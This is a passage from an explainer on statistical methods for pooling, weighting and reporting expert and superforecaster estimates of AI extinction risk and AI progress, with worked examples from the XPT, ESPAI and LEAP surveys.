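The "surprisingly popular" method applies the same idea to questions with a fixed set of answers. As *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) describes it, the analyst picks the answer that more people gave than the group predicted. Suppose 65% of people say that a certain large city is its state's capital, but people predict on average that 75% will say so. "No" gets 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the analyst picks "no". People who know that the city is not the capital also expect many others to get it wrong, which lowers the average prediction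 for "no".

Prelec and colleagues, who invented the method, proved that in the limit of a very large crowd it finds the right answer even when the majority is wrong. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes the version for two possible answers, in which respondents report what their own evidence suggests and estimate what share of others have evidence pointing the same way. The proof assumes that people reason correctly from their evidence to what others will have seen. The method returns an answer rather than a probability, so it can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk.

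Practical tests of this family of methods have used questions whose answers people can look up or soon observe. For example, Peker and Wilkening's related method improved calibration on statements about state capitals. Success on such questions is only weak evidence that the methods would work for forecasts of extinction, where people may be much worse at guessing what others know.

Of the three AI surveys, the XPT comes closest to collecting what these methods need because it used reciprocal scoring. ESPAI's headline question asked only for respondents' own estimates, and LEAP's question about the pace of AI progress asked only for a prediction about the panel.

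Pivoting would still be risky with the XPT's data, because the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. If the average answer were 10% and the average prediction 12%, the formula would give 6%, as though private evidence pointed to a lower risk. The formula can also give impossible results for small probabilities, such as −1% when the average answer is 3% and the average prediction is 5%.

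### Better information or cancelled errors?

If averaging helps mainly because errors cancel, there is little private evidence to recover and little reason to extremize. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested this in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* with the bias-information-noise model, which divides a forecaster's error into three parts: bias, a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low; noise, variation caused by irrelevant signals; and error from lacking relevant information.

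The model needs forecasts of many events with known outcomes. Variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcomes is information, and the rest is noise. The researchers used four years of data from the Good Judgment Project, a team in the forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence agencies. They compared individual forecasts with pooled ones and worked out how much of the improvement came from each part.

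For people without forecasting training who worked alone, averaging probabilities 30 days before the outcome improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Reducing noise improved the score by 0.07, while greater bias and lost information together worsened it by 0.02. Averaging probits avoided most of this loss, but almost all of its benefit came from reducing noise. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 helped only a little, again mostly by reducing noise.

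Prediction markets and some more complex methods also recovered information. One, a Bayesian method, allows for both noise and private evidence, and usually extremizes from 50%. Its advantage was smallest where people had already shared what they knew. Among teammates, nearly all the disagreement seemed to be noise, and the method did worse than averaging probits because it treated some of that noise as information. For superforecasters, no method clearly beat a plain average.

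The results also show that extremizing can help for reasons unrelated to private evidence. In forecasts made further ahead, the Bayesian method gained more by correcting bias than by combining information, because individual forecasts were too close to 50%. An extremizing factor fitted to past forecasts can therefore be large even if everyone has the same evidence.

Satopää and colleagues suggest that people are often about equally ignorant of the distant future, and that private information appears mainly as an event approaches. If so, forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 should contain very little private evidence. But the longest forecasts in their analysis looked only about 60 days ahead, so applying this to 2100 is a large extrapolation. Researchers could start by analyzing the AI questions from the XPT and LEAP that have already resolved. This would show how much of the disagreement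 about near-term AI progress is noise, but it could not show the same for extinction.

### How much evidence do AI experts share?

Nobody has measured f or λ for an AI panel. There are, however, several documented reasons to expect a large overlap.

| Panel | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | Respondents had all published at six leading venues, and the invitation linked to earlier results | They read many of the same papers, and some knew the earlier 5% |
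| XPT | Participants received a list of earlier estimates and read their teammates' reasoning | Their answers depend partly on the same few numbers and arguments |
| LEAP | The institute reports the panel's results between surveys | Later answers include some of what other panelists thought |

The XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four were 5%, and the other three were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One participant suspected that many people took 10% to be the pessimists' view and did not want to go above it. Another thought that about an eighth of their group had copied the structure of Joseph Carlsmith's model and put in their own numbers.

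These are recollections, and no experiment tested how the list affected the answers. The organisers could have tested this by giving the list to a random half of the participants. The answers still varied widely, but the list may have pulled the whole distribution towards 5%. If so, any error in those earlier estimates affects many of the answers, and pooling will not remove it.

Some experts surely have private evidence. LEAP's panel includes employees of AI companies, some of whom probably know about systems their employers have not released. Such knowledge is most useful for forecasting what AI will be able to do next year. It is less useful for forecasting whether AI will eventually cause extinction. Colleagues at the same company also share much of it.

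The best evidence comes from what happened when people exchanged their reasons. If private evidence were important, sharing it should not only bring people closer together but also move everyone in the direction of the combined evidence, often past the original average. In the ten-respondent example with a private share of one tenth and a starting probability of 50%, all ten should end up at 0.49%, although only one began that low.

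In the adversarial collaboration between people sceptical and people concerned about AI risk, however, the two groups' medians stayed far apart after eight weeks. Averaging the log-odds of the two initial medians, 0.10% and 25%, gives 1.8%. If private evidence had accounted for a tenth of the movement in log-odds from 50% to 1.8%, a full exchange among the 22 participants should have taken all of them to about 1 in 250,000. A different starting probability would change that number, but the two groups should still have reached the same probability.

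People do not always revise their beliefs as the model requires, so the result doesn't prove that the participants had no private evidence. They may have been stubborn or failed to explain what they knew, although each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The simplest explanation is that they interpreted largely the same evidence differently, or started from different assumptions about how the world changes. The XPT supports the same explanation, but more weakly, because many participants took little part in its discussions.

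An extremizing factor close to 1 is therefore the most defensible choice for forecasts of AI extinction. This judgment rests on indirect evidence, so it helps to check how much a small private share would matter. For a panel of ten, a private share of 1% gives a factor of 1.09, which changes the pooled 5.8% to 4.5% if the analyst starts from 50%, or to 6.7% if the analyst starts from 1%.

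## Weigh forecasters by their record on AI

So far every respondent has counted equally. Performance weighting gives more influence to people who forecast well in the past. On the log-odds scale, the pooled answer becomes

w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ

where Lᵢ is respondent i's log-odds, wᵢ is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose two of the ten invented respondents have the best records, and the analyst lets them share half of the total weight:

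| Best records | Their answers | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (equal weights) | | 5.8% |
| D and G | 2% and 10% | 5.3% |
| A and B | 0.1% and 0.5% | 1.7% |
| I and J | 50% and 90% | 20.8% |

Weighting forecasters by their record hardly changes the headline forecast if the best forecasters are near the middle of the group, but changes it by a factor of more than three if they are at one end. In that case, misjudging who is skilled distorts the forecast just as much.

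### How long a record has to be

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to other people, measured over many questions so that luck matters less. The number of questions needed can be large. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by an average of 0.02 per question in the long run, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. After 38 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√38, or 0.024, which is larger than the difference itself. It would take about 225 questions for the difference to reach twice its standard error, and more if the outcomes were positively correlated. Four questions about AI benchmarks may provide little more evidence of skill than one, because their outcomes may all depend on how fast AI is improving.

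Weighting helps most when forecasters differ greatly in skill. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI forecasting systems with ten professional forecasters from Metaculus. A team of the ten best systems finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 systems finished 12.08 points behind. If the organisers chose the ten using the same questions, some of the smaller team's advantage over the full group is luck.

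The record also has to be on AI questions, because an excellent general record may not prevent large errors about AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Within months, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these seven mathematical problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes.

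Testing whether short-run skill carries over to long-run questions takes decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues began the research for *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* in 1988, extended it in 1997 and did the final analysis in 2022 and 2023. There is no comparable study of forecasts about advanced AI.

### The first results from the XPT

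The XPT's 38 resolved questions covered AI, climate technology and weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

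Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, more than five times the gap between the groups. So for these questions, pooling mattered far more than choosing the right group. Individual participants did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule. Anyone who weights forecasters by their record should therefore score a simple trend line too.

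The groups tied overall, but their records on AI differed greatly. Four of the questions concerned benchmarks or competitions on which AI improved faster than participants expected. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

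| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One way to turn such results into weights is to multiply each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by 65 to 1. If they all reflect one surprise about the speed of AI, a ratio of about 3 to 1 is more reasonable. Applied to the groups' medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, these ratios give the following weighted means:

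| Weight on experts | Weighted mean |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 2.3% |
| 98.5% | 3.0% |

Even the strongest reading of the record less than doubles the estimate, because a weighted mean can't exceed the experts' own 3%.

The climate questions are a reason to be careful with these weights. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on AI may reflect knowledge of the field, or just a habit of expecting rapid progress that happened to suit AI in this period.

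A good record on AI does little to show whose view of extinction to trust. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so weighting individuals by their record would have had little effect on the XPT's extinction estimate.

### LEAP's forecasts and what followed

LEAP's experts made their first forecasts in 2025, when they could draw on much more recent AI systems, but many of their forecasts were still too low. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Members of the public expected 50%, and only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 94% by September 2026.

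In a later survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the panel forecast results on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that it had solved 5 of 15 problems, and that four earlier models had solved three different ones between them. With so few problems, the score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. It is still well above the median expert forecast for 2026, but it is a noisy measure of how much AI had improved.

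The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast, and the other two forecasts were less than half an hour higher, with seven months of the year still to come.

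LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. Todd notes that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

If that solution counts as a "yes", the experts' 60% forecast for 2040 gets a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The experts were much further off on timing. According to the website AIgazine, they gave 20% for 2030, a forecast that scores 0.64. Anyone who used the 2040 forecast for a decision about 2026 would have been badly misled, even though the experts thought the event more likely than not by 2040.

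### Who came closest, and how sure is the pattern?

Todd scored forecasts by several groups against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted for the next six months generally took six to 18 months.

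Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd, who expected faster progress than most LEAP panelists, put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

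Todd offers two explanations for these errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters did not know whether the faster trend would last, so forecasting halfway between the old and new trends seemed sensible. People also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score has risen from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress may later raise it from 10% to 20%, and someone who expects another two percentage points will forecast far too low. Todd reports better forecasts after correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025.

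Superforecasters seem to have adjusted too. In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, they expected an AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the experts' date. An analyst who gave superforecasters less weight because they predicted slower progress in 2022 would be correcting for a difference from the experts that has since reversed.

Some comparisons exaggerate the pattern because they include only questions that have already resolved. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as "yes" in 2026, but not as "no" until 2030. Suppose a panel gives 50% to each of 100 such events and is perfectly calibrated. If 15 have happened by 2026, a score based on resolved questions will include only those 15, all of which happened despite the panel's 50% forecasts. This problem affects both the Millennium Prize result and the FrontierMath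 result, in which the level forecast for 2030 was reached early.

Questions whose deadlines have passed are a fairer test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecast was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast of 60% was somewhat low compared with the result of 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. These errors were all underestimates, but they were much smaller than the errors for mathematics in 2026.

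Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, AI 2027, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the predictions that 352 AI researchers made in 2016 about 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall. So there is strong evidence that the public, superforecasters and most experts have underestimated AI progress since about 2022. That evidence is strongest in mathematics, but it does not support a permanent rule that AI arrives sooner than people expect.

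### Why pooling cannot remove a common error

Pooling does not remove an error that every forecaster makes. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6% to an event that happened. The arithmetic mean of these forecasts is 5.5%, and pooling them by the geometric mean of odds gives 4.5%. No pooling rule that stays between the two forecasts could give more than 8.6%.

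Extremizing pushes a forecast away from 50%, which can make such an error worse. With the factor of √3 that worked well on everyday questions, it turns the 4.5% into 0.5% and worsens the log score from 3.1 to 5.3. Extremizing treats the forecasters' agreement that gold was unlikely as evidence, but that agreement came partly from a mistake they shared.

The ten invented answers show how the error grows. Suppose all ten respondents underrated the pace of AI, and each should have given three times the odds that they did:

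| Method | As answered | Without the common error |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Median | 5% | 13.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized from 50% (d = 2) | 0.37% | 3.2% |

In the third row, the odds are too low by a factor of three. In the last row, they are one-ninth of what the same method would have given without the error. Extremizing multiplies the pooled answer's whole distance from the starting probability, including the part caused by the common error. With a starting probability of 1%, extremizing would push the forecast in the opposite direction from the error, but any gain in accuracy would be luck.

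Performance weights reduce a common error only if some respondents avoided it or made a smaller one. If everyone's odds are too low by the same factor, reweighting the respondents leaves that factor unchanged. The analyst then has to correct the pooled forecast itself, as Bright Line Watch does for its experts' pessimism, and needs resolved questions of the same type to do so. Such questions exist for next year's benchmark scores but not for extinction, so any correction to extinction forecasts has to rest on an argument that errors in forecasting AI's abilities carry over to forecasts of its dangers.

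### From underrated abilities to underrated risk

The forecasts give this argument some support. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability of AI extinction by 2100 when told to assume that AGI, or AI with a similarly transformative effect, arrives by 2070. People who think AGI is distant therefore have a reason to raise their risk estimates when progress is faster than they expected.

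The size of the increase depends on how likely they thought AGI was to begin with. If extinction from AI requires AGI, then

P(extinction by year t) = P(AGI by t) × P(extinction by t, if AGI by t)

Faster progress mainly raises the first part, the chance that AGI arrives by the deadline. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so raising that to 100% would multiply that expert's extinction estimate for 2100 by only 1.25 if the second part, the chance of extinction given AGI, stayed the same. The effect can be much larger for a near deadline. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was one in a million. Raising the 1% to 50% would multiply the risk by 50, to 1 in 20,000, which is still very low.

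The superforecasters' own conditional answers set a similar limit. If they became certain of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their 0.38% would rise by a factor of four to five, to between 1.5% and 1.9%, still well below the AI experts' 3%. Most of the remaining difference would have to come from beliefs about what AGI would do.

Those beliefs could also change. If AGI arrives sooner, there will be less time to make it safe and more years before 2100 in which it could cause a catastrophe. Both would raise the second part of the formula. But rapid progress may also alarm governments and companies into acting earlier. Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities may also have overestimated how hard it is to control, and benchmark results can't show whether they did.

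High benchmark scores also have to translate into power over the physical world before they matter for extinction. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who expected AI to be slow both to solve hard problems and to change society was wrong about the first but has so far been right about the second. That person's low estimate of extinction risk may depend on the second belief rather than the first.

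Errors about dates affect a question without a deadline even less. A researcher who gave 5% to ESPAI's headline question and expected AGI in 2080 need not change that estimate on learning that AGI will come in 2035. The estimate should rise only if an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one, or if the researcher had doubted that AGI would ever come.

A better test would use short-run questions chosen for their connection to the risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simple networks of questions whose answers would be informative about a larger question, using AI risk as the test case. A good record of forecasting whether AI systems resist control would be better evidence of a person's accuracy on extinction than a good record of forecasting mathematics benchmarks. For now, it is reasonable to treat the benchmark record as a reason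 to move AGI dates earlier and as a weaker reason to raise extinction estimates, though nobody can yet measure by how much.

### Rewarding people for predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring lets organisers score forecasters before the outcome is known. They divide the forecasters into two groups and ask each group to predict the other's median forecast. They can then apply an ordinary scoring rule, using that median instead of the true outcome. If the median is m and a forecaster predicts r, the penalty might be (r − m)².

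The hope is that accuracy gives everyone a common target. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes a stable Schelling point, an answer people converge on without agreeing on it in advance. To predict a careful group's answer, a forecaster has to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence.

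Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions whose outcomes could be checked. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to a proper scoring rule based on actual outcomes, or to a control group with neither reward. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that people under reciprocal scoring spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those scored on outcomes. The incentive therefore makes people work harder on their forecasts.

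The same review gives a reason to doubt that the experiment tested the method as people would use it. Participants may have had a stronger incentive to be truthful than they would have had when predicting a group no more skilled than themselves. A second study in the 2021 paper applied the method to a question whose outcome nobody could observe, so it could only demonstrate the procedure. The review classes reciprocal scoring as a group version of output agreement, a method that pays people for matching answers, whether those answers are accurate or just a shared guess.

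Suppose a forecaster has private evidence that puts the risk at 20% but expects the other group's median to be 5%. If the median is 5%, predicting 5% has a penalty of zero and predicting 20% has a penalty of 0.0225, so the best prediction leaves out the private evidence. The forecaster can gain from that evidence only by persuading the other group first, which is one reason to combine the method with discussion, as the XPT did.

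A familiar number can also be the safest prediction of what other forecasters will say, even if none of them believes it. Four of the seven earlier estimates in the XPT's background material on AI risk were 5%, so a participant with no idea what others would conclude could reasonably have guessed that they would stay close to 5%.

Weighting people by their reciprocal scores could therefore favour conventional opinions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the XPT participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of extinction. They may have been better forecasters in general, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do. Most participants gave low probabilities, so someone with a low estimate would predict the group well without special skill. In the ten-respondent example, if everyone guessed that the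 others agreed with them, E and F would predict the median of 5% perfectly and J would come last, whatever the true risk.

On the Olympiad question, for example, a participant in 2022 might have had good reason to give AI a 50% chance of a gold-level result by July 2025. If asked to predict the superforecasters' answer, that participant would have earned the best reciprocal score by answering 2.3%. Organisers can ask for the participant's own view separately, but they can't learn from the reciprocal score that it was the better forecast.

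## Test which choices change the headline, and report it

Two careful analysts can start from the same answers, make a reasonable choice at every step and still publish different headlines. A sensitivity test measures how much each choice matters. It has five steps:

1. List every choice and write down a default for each, with a reason, before looking at the answers.
2. List the alternatives that an informed person could defend.
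3. Change one choice at a time, leaving the others at their defaults, and record the new headline.
4. Change two choices together wherever one affects what the other does.
5. Divide each result by the default result.

Setting the defaults early stops analysts from picking the method that gives the headline they prefer. Grace and colleagues publicly registered their 2023 survey and its analysis in advance for a similar reason.

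Ratios suit small probabilities because expected harm changes in the same proportion. A ratio of 0.5 is as large a change as a ratio of 2. Comparing odds is better for probabilities above one half. Going from 50% to 99% less than doubles the probability, but it cuts the chance that the event won't happen by a factor of fifty.

### The ten answers under different choices

For the ten invented answers, the default is the geometric mean of odds, with the lowest answer left at 0.1%, an extremizing factor of 1, a starting probability of 50% and no private evidence. The geometric mean is a useful default for this test because it changes when any answer changes, while the median would hide any effect of the lowest one.

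| Choice changed | New setting | Headline | Ratio to default |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.8% | 1 |
| Pooling rule | Median | 5.0% | 0.87 |
| Pooling rule | Trimmed mean, one answer off each end | 11.7% | 2.0 |
| Pooling rule | Arithmetic mean | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| Lowest answer | One in a million | 3.0% | 0.52 |
| Lowest answer | Left out | 8.8% | 1.5 |
| Extremizing factor | 1.73 | 0.78% | 0.14 |
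| Starting probability | 1% | 5.8% | 1 |
| Private evidence | 1% of the total (factor 1.09) | 4.5% | 0.79 |
| Private evidence | 10% of the total (factor 1.9) | 0.49% | 0.085 |
| Factor and starting probability | 1.73 and 10% | 3.8% | 0.66 |
| Factor and starting probability | 1.73 and 1% | 18.6% | 3.2 |
| Private evidence and starting probability | 10% and 1% | 23.6% | 4.1 |
| Factor and lowest answer | 1.73 and one in a million | 0.24% | 0.041 |
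| Factor and pooling rule | 1.73 and arithmetic mean | 7.0% | 1.2 |

The starting probability affects the headline only when the extremizing factor differs from its default of 1, so an analyst who tested one change at a time would miss its effect. With a factor of 1.73, moving the starting probability from 50% to 1% raises the headline from 0.78% to 18.6%, a 24-fold difference.

Switching to the arithmetic mean triples the headline, and extremizing from 50% divides it by seven. The last row combines the two changes and gives 7.0%, close to the default. Someone who tested only that combination might think the result was robust, because the two large effects nearly cancel.

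Some combinations of choices make no sense. With ten forecasters, the private share determines the extremizing factor, so changing both would count the same adjustment twice.

The published range should cover only the choices the analyst is willing to defend. For extinction, where there is little reason to extremize, the table supports a headline of 5.8% and a range of about 3% to 18%. Including every row would widen the range to 0.24%–23.6%, but most of the extra width would come from starting probabilities and factors that nobody has good reason to adopt.

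### The same choices in real surveys

The following cases come from surveys of AI risk or progress. For dates, the ratio compares the number of years counted from the survey date.

| Choice | Case | Figures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public answer format | AI extinction by 2100, "1 in X" or percentages | 1 in 30 million, 2% | 600,000 |
| Population asked | AI extinction by 2100, XPT superforecasters or AI experts | 0.38%, 3% | 7.9 |
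| Tasks or occupations | ESPAI 2023, even chance of full automation | 24 years, 93 years | 3.9 |
| Median or mean | ESPAI 2023, headline question | 5%, 16.2% | 3.2 |
| Expert wording | ESPAI 2023 medians, "AI advances" or "inability to control" | 5%, 10% | 2.0 |

Across both tables, the public's answer format has by far the largest effect. However, the organisers added examples of rare events at the same time, and nobody has tested the same change on AI experts. Extremizing has the next largest effect, a 24-fold range, followed by the population asked. Asking about tasks or occupations changes the result by a factor of three or four, as does the choice of pooling rule. The ten-respondent result ranges from 3.0% to 8.8% depending on how the lowest answer is treated, also a factor of three. Changing the question's wording for experts has the smallest effect.

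Even the size of that last effect depends on the choice of summary statistic. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a mean of 19.4% for the question about inability to control AI, only 1.2 times the mean for the question about AI advances.

The choice between median and mean matters for dates too. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when human-level AI would become 50% likely. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers could raise the mean far more than early answers could lower it.

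Choices also differ in whether they can be tested on existing data. Pooling rules and caps on extreme answers only summarise existing answers, so anyone who has the data can try another rule. Extremizing also uses the existing answers, but adds an assumption about what the respondents knew. Wording, answer format and population change what the survey measures, and no reanalysis can recover the answers that a different question or different people would have given. A sensitivity test on one dataset therefore misses some of the largest effects in the table, which the analyst has to look for in other surveys.

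Comparisons between surveys usually change several things at once. Kestin and Soares put a question adapted from ESPAI to people attending a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer of the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The median is about ten times ESPAI's, but the audience had chosen to attend, the question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and more than two years had passed since ESPAI.

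The Harvard survey also offered seven ranges instead of asking for a number. The lowest was "under 5%", so someone whose estimate was 0.1% gave the same answer as someone whose estimate was 4%. If the ten invented respondents had chosen from these ranges, and the analyst had replaced each range with its midpoint, their median would have risen from 5% to 12.5% without any change in their beliefs.

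### Headlines that count people

The same 1,321 answers to ESPAI's main question support three accurate headlines: the median researcher gives a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the average answer is 16%, and nearly half of researchers give at least 10%. The third sounds the most alarming. It is a threshold statistic, the share of respondents whose answer reaches a chosen level.

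A writer could change the headline from "most researchers see a serious risk" to "only a tenth do" by raising the probability that counts as serious. On the long-run impact of human-level AI, Grace and colleagues found that 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, 38% gave at least 10%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%.

Reporting only the share of people at or above a threshold also discards how far each answer is from it. Suppose four members of one panel say 10% and six say 9%, while in another panel four say 90% and six say 0%. In both panels, 40% of people give at least 10%, although the first panel nearly agrees and the second is sharply split. The means are 9.4% and 36%, and the medians are 9% and 0%.

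Threshold statistics and averages can also show different trends. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. A journalist could report either a sharp fall in concern or no change. Answers to ESPAI's direct question about extinction or disempowerment suggest no change, since the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% and the median stayed at 5%. But that question received only 149 answers in 2022, so a modest change in either direction would be hard to detect.

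Some polls state the threshold in words rather than numbers, which makes the result harder to interpret. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents warned of moderate risk. One respondent might call a 1% chance of human extinction moderate while another reserves the word for 30%, so this share can't be converted into a probability.

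The same applies to the share of respondents who support a policy. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may favour a slowdown because the stakes are so high, while someone who puts it at 20% may oppose one because they think it would fail.

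Threshold statistics are still useful for showing how common a view is. They work best when reported with the median and the mean, using a threshold the organisers chose before seeing the answers.

### What to report

A reader needs eight items to judge a pooled forecast. The right-hand column fills them in for ESPAI's headline question.

| Item | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Exact question, with any deadline or condition | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment caused by future AI advances; no deadline |
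| Population and date | Authors at six AI venues in 2022, surveyed in October 2023 |
| Response rate and number of answers | 15%; 1,321 answers from a random subset of respondents |
| Median and middle half | 5%; the middle half spans 19 percentage points |
| Mean | 16.2% |
| Treatment of zeros and invalid answers | Zeros kept; two answers to the extinction questions removed for being below 0% or above 100% |
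| Extremizing factor and starting probability | No extremizing |
| Range under other defensible choices | Medians of 5% to 10% and means of 14.4% to 19.4% across three similar wordings |

Printing both ends of the middle half of the answers is better than printing only its width. Grace and colleagues give only the width for this question, which is 19 percentage points. The lower end must be between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper end must be between 19% and 24%. People favour round numbers, so 1% and 20% are a likely pair.

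A margin of error can't replace the range that contains the middle half of the answers. The answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 15.0% to 17.4%. That interval makes the result look precise, but the choice between mean and median alone changes the result by 11 points.

Written as a paragraph, the report on ESPAI's question could read:

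In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 15% of those it could reach took part. A random subset of 1,321 respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, and 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. Both the median and the mean include answers of 0% unchanged, and neither was extremized. Two similar questions, one with a 100-year deadline, had medians of 5% and 10% and means of 14.4% and 19.4%. Nobody knows how accurate these forecasts are.

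If there is room for only one sentence, it could be: "In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 5%, but nearly half put it at 10% or more." This leaves out the response rate and the mean but keeps the event, the date and the disagreement.

For forecasts of dates, the template needs two points on the pooled curve and the range of individual probabilities at each. Adamczewski suggests similar wording, but admits that even "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, because no respondent was asked directly about 2048 or 2103. Adamczewski would also round those years to 2050 and 2100, since rounding loses nothing of value. The range of individual probabilities overstates how much respondents would disagree if they had all answered the same question, because part of it comes from differences in question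 format.

### Signs of a bad summary

Several common mistakes are visible without access to the data:

- The summary names the wrong average. IFLScience called ESPAI's 5% the "mean prediction", but the mean was more than three times as high.
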